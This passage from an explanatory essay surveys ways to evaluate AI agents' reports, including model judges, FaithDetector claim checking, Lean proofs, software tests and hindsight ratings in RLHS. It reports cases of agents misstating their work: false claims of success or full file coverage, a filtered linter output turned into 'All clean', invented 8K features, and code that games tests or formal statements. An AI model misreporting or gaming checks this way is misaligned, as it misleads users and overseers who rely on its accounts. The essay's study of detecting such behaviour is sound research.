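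| Self-assessment (Shao and colleagues) | One model, for proofs the verifier scores highly | The same model, for matching the verifier's score and listing real faults | The model learns to share the verifier's mistakes |
| Add-on (Dietz and colleagues) | The original model, with no further training | An add-on, trained on labelled examples of misbehaviour | False alarms, and faults unlike the examples |

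Some agents in OverclaimBench falsely claimed to have read every file. A translator rewarded for preserving the agent's conclusions would repeat that claim in clearer prose. Self-assessment would help only if the verifier could check which files the agent had opened. Otherwise, the agent would get full marks for both its review and its favorable assessment of that review.

A confession has a better chance, because the agent would have to list "read every file" as an instruction and say whether it had followed it. OverclaimBench's prompts also asked about scope, but agents had to answer in the report itself, where admitting a gap could make the work look worse. Greenblatt's agents usually answered direct questions honestly afterwards, even without a special reward for honesty. A researcher could ask for a confession after each OverclaimBench review and compare it with the list of untouched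 files. This would show whether agents that mislead readers in the report admit the gap when doing so carries no penalty.

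## Does it help to judge evidence instead of the agent's account?

A confession is still the agent's account, so a judge has to decide whether to believe it. Evidence that the agent doesn't write is more reliable. The record of the run is usually the easiest such evidence to get, and a short program can check some claims against it, as in OverclaimBench.

Most claims need more interpretation, so developers often give a language model the whole run, normally including the agent's own narration, and ask whether the agent succeeded. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers changed the narration but kept the agent's actions fixed, and model judges then accepted more failed runs as successes. Warning the judges reduced this effect but did not remove it.

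### Having the record without using it

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether model judges can spot false successes, which are runs where the agent says a job is done when it isn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund has gone through when the database shows no refund. The runs came from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service at an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program compares each run's final state with the correct one, so the right verdict doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

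Five language models judged 295 of these runs. The table gives AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge in every row.

| What the judge received | Best score |
|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.576 |
| The whole run and a checklist | 0.576 |
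| The whole run, with instructions to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 |
| Only the customer's requests and the tools' outputs | 0.605 |
| The run and a specification of the correct result | 0.632 |
| The run without the agent's closing message | 0.640 |

Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. Removing the closing message helped Sonnet only a little. The judges still did badly when they saw none of the agent's words, so confident language can't be the whole problem. They had the tools' outputs but mostly failed to work out what had happened from them.

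Advani also compared failures that the agent had reported as successes with failures it had admitted. In 70–82% of pairs, the judges thought the admitted failure was more likely to have failed, although both had. An agent trained on such verdicts would get more reward for falsely claiming success than for admitting failure. Again, the judges' preference may have less to do with wording than Advani suggests, because it was just as clear when they saw only the requests and the tools' outputs. Agents may mostly admit failures that are obvious anyway, such as when a tool returned an error.

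A second test, on agents that operate personal apps through code, is a poor measure of how good the judges were. They had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, but every run in the test had failed. A perfect judge would have said no every time and scored about 0.5, so the best score of 0.54 is little evidence that judges did worse here than in the first test.

Simple classifiers that count words and pairs of words did much better on the customer-service runs, scoring about 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. If a person could review only a tenth of the runs, the classifier's selection would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's, though half of the runs the classifier selected would be false alarms. The classifier takes about a millisecond per run, while a model judge takes about four seconds, so it is a fast way to decide which runs a person should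 review.

The classifier would make a poor reward, though, because it learns what failed runs tend to look like, not whether the refund went through. When Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or the reverse, its score fell to 0.67–0.69. Rewriting honest admissions in a confident style also changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly 20–25% of cases. An agent trained against such a classifier might be able to raise its reward just by changing its vocabulary.

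### Checking one claim at a time

Yang and colleagues' detector, FaithDetector, checks only whether the record supports each claim in the agent's report. It doesn't decide whether the agent succeeded.

They built it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which receives the complete report and the record of the work that preceded it. The model picks out the checkable claims, looks for evidence about each one, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, giving a reason and an excerpt from the record. Its instructions use the four categories of unfaithful claim that Yang and colleagues had found in earlier reports. One instruction, for example, is to check whether a test result belongs to the version the agent is describing.

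For comparison, Yang and colleagues gave the same model the same reports and records and just asked it to find any unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on the 2,356 claims with firm verdicts. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 (87.0%) | 289 (59.7%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 (2.2%) | 78 (4.2%) |
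| Share of alarms that were right | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines the share of cases a method catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and is low if either share is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector's lead of 12.64 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

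The plain request missed two-fifths of the unfaithful claims even with the entire record available. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the saved code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, while the plain request found nothing clearly wrong with the summary.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the procedure made the difference. The four categories may have helped the model know where to look, or going claim by claim may have kept it from skimming. The scores also depend on Yang and colleagues' labels, which could contain some of the same mistakes the detector makes.

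This kind of checking suits work where software logs nearly everything the agent does and the report is mainly about actions and observations. Even in programming, the available records can be too incomplete. Yang and colleagues couldn't use them to settle 56 of 395 claims that agents had taken back after users challenged them. The check also requires a capable model to search the whole record for every report, which takes a lot of computation on long tasks.

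An accurate report can describe poor work, so a developer still needs a separate score for the task. Yang and colleagues propose testing an evaluator with three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate, and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same task score, and the accurate one should get the highest reporting score. They include the hedged report because an agent penalised only for false claims can avoid the penalty by claiming very little.

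An agent can also influence what goes into the record. In one case, an agent ran a program that looks for errors in code, but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". That left one line, which showed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. The filter had much the same effect as hiding the error messages in the CUDA example, although nothing in the record suggests that the agent meant to hide anything. A careful checker can object that the remaining line shows only that the program ran, but can't recover the missing warnings.

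A checker can also be too strict. One agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file, which the command normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. An agent trained on such verdicts would have a reason to add pointless confirmations to its log, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. Yang and colleagues also warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it, though they haven't tried using their own detector as a reward.

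### Proofs that a program can check

A record shows what an agent did, but someone still has to decide whether the agent succeeded. With a machine-checked proof, a program makes that decision. In the programming language Lean, for example, a user writes a mathematical statement and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

A long prose proof may persuade a tired referee even if one step is wrong, but confident wording has no effect on the proof checker Lean. Its false positive rate is therefore close to zero for the exact statement in the file, and the only practical way to get a proof accepted is to find a valid one. A model has a reason to bluff only if the developer also rewards claims without proofs, in which case the payoff threshold from Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments matters.

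On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The release contained both formalized and unformalized proofs. Around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

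OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena. Lean would catch this kind of error, but the withdrawals are weak evidence that checking helps, because all three came from a single mistake and more than half of all the manuscripts had no Lean code.

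In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they describe as normal for research mathematics. Comparing error rates in manuscripts with and without Lean code would be more informative than the three withdrawals.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file. It can't check that this statement is the one people care about. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

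$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3: \quad a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it, so this slip would do little harm to someone trying to prove the theorem. It would matter if an agent had to find a counterexample, because the agent could submit three zeros and Lean would confirm that the formal statement is false. Slips are dangerous when they make a task easier, because the proof still passes.

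A Lean file can also prove less than the manuscript does. Xena counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the manuscript came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

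Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena wrote that people still hadn't done this systematically, but saw no reason to expect problems.

Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. The flawed version of Fermat's theorem takes two lines of Lean, while Anthropic's formal proof of the theorem takes 13 million lines. But readers also have to understand the definitions a statement uses. The AI company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding its statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, and considers the proof itself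 the best evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition would probably make the theorem false, and then no proof of it would pass.

Checking the evidence can take a lot of computing resources. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough. The author also ran the code in isolation, because AI-written code could delete files.

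Proofs of this kind suit mathematics and the parts of software whose required behavior can be specified exactly. An agent could game the check by choosing an easier statement to prove, hiding a convenient definition among thousands of lines, or exploiting a bug in Lean. Lean had a bug this year that affected the soundness of its checks. The first two are much harder if the developer writes the statement and definitions before the agent starts, but that isn't possible when the agent's job includes working out what to prove.

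### Code that passes its tests

Software tests resemble machine-checked proofs in that a program determines whether the work passes. But a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, while a proof covers every case in its statement. Developers also want code to have qualities that neither tests nor proofs measure.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a fuller review of the agents' code. METR, which evaluates AI agents, gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its researchers picked one run per task at random and judged whether the project could adopt the code without substantial further work. The agents often wrote code that worked but lacked adequate tests or documentation, or broke the project's formatting rules.

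That was a small study of early-2025 agents, with METR's own staff as judges. METR (2026) ran a larger one, recruiting maintainers of the projects concerned and paying them a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The maintainers reviewed code written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, for tasks in the popular benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed the original human solutions for comparison.

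Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI contributions, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. They would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the tests. Many of the rejected ones had functional errors, so the agent had passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. The newest models involved are about a year old, and current ones may do better.

The two studies found different gaps that call for different remedies. More tests or a formal specification would catch more of the functional errors, but neither would reveal hard-to-read code or missing documentation. Someone has to check readability and documentation, and an agent rewarded only for passing tests has no reason to spend effort on them. The same problem arises in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of paying for the part of a job that is easy to measure.

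Tests are still very useful as a reward, because they run quickly with few resources and their results don't depend on how persuasive the agent is. They suit tasks where the important behaviour is easy to trigger. But an agent can game them by writing code that works only on the expected inputs, much as Wen and colleagues' models did when their reward depended on two easy tests.

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but mathematicians also want to know why the theorem is true and how it relates to earlier work. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better explanations and citations in future releases. Readers will again have to judge those, and they might be persuaded by a well-written account.

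### Rating advice after its consequences

Much work has no certificate and no good test, but its quality becomes clear when someone relies on it. One agent that Yang and colleagues studied reported that it had fixed an error in displaying a saved session. The user rebuilt the program, tried again and wrote that it was "broken still". An evaluator might have rated the work favourably when the report arrived, but would not have done so after the user tried the fix.

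In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on this kind of delayed rating. They simulated the consequences because waiting for real ones is slow and can harm people. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a user talks to an assistant and makes a decision. A language model then simulates what happens next, and an evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing this.

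They used three settings: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. In the shop, the assistant can see a table with the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer can't see the features and has to ask. Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. The customer's true benefit, $U$, is

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a television without 8K
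- the lowest price of any 8K television on offer, divided by the price paid, for buying one with 8K.

So buying a suitable television at twice the necessary price scores 0.5, and buying nothing scores higher than buying the wrong television.

Let $s$ be the true facts about the products and $z$ the customer's state of mind after the conversation. An immediate rating and a hindsight rating estimate the benefit in different ways:

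$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\,[U(s,z)].$$

The immediate rating averages over the customer's beliefs, $b$, which the assistant can change by talking. The hindsight rating averages over the simulator's predictions, $P$, which are based on its own information, $w$. Developers can keep the conversation out of $w$. Falsely claiming that a television has 8K then raises the immediate rating but can't change the simulator's predictions about the television. $U$ still depends on the customer's state of mind, which affects what they buy, so a false claim that leads to a bad purchase lowers the hindsight rating.

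Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as assistants, using 10,000 comparisons per setting. A larger Llama model played the customer, the simulator and the evaluator. When assistants were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training, but the true benefit to customers fell below zero in the shop setting. In one example, the assistant trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The assistant trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the options had it.

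They then tested two shopping assistants with 200 people, who learned whether their purchase met the requirement only after giving a first rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the item | 64% | 23% |

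People were about equally happy with both assistants at the end of the conversation, although one of them left the average customer worse off than buying nothing. A developer who looked only at these first ratings would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. The ratings had no significant correlation with the true benefit for the assistant that left customers worse off, though they did for the other.

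The training also had some effect outside the shop. On benchmarks that test for made-up information, the hindsight-trained assistant averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate ratings.

The study used only ten scenarios, and participants chose from a few fixed questions and read replies generated in advance. The outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate, since the product table already lists whether a television has 8K. Predicting whether a change to a large program will cause trouble six months later is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more elaborate simulation.

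Hindsight ratings therefore suit advice and other work whose results appear soon or can be simulated well. Each rated conversation requires either an extra simulation or a wait for the real consequences.

An assistant could still exploit what the evaluator doesn't learn. In the study with people, buyers found out whether the product met their requirement, but not whether a cheaper one would have too. If training ratings rely on the same information, the assistant has little reason to mention the cheaper product. Customers who bought nothing got no further information, so the assistant might also go unpunished for talking someone out of a good purchase. If evaluators judge real consequences, an agent could favour work that fails only after it has been rated.

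Errors in the simulator matter too. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions, because they don't depend on what it tells the customer. But the assistant can still steer the customer towards products that the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that every expensive television has 8K, an assistant that recommends expensive ones will score well. The customer gets bad advice, even though the assistant hasn't given the evaluator a false account.

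Advani's customer-service runs suggest that false successes might be less common when someone can see the consequences of an agent's actions before it finishes. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently, false successes made up 3% of failures, compared with 45–48% in the airline and shop tasks. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only business of this kind in the data and may differ from the others in many ways. Researchers could test it by letting the airline's customers look up their own bookings while keeping the agents and tasks the same.
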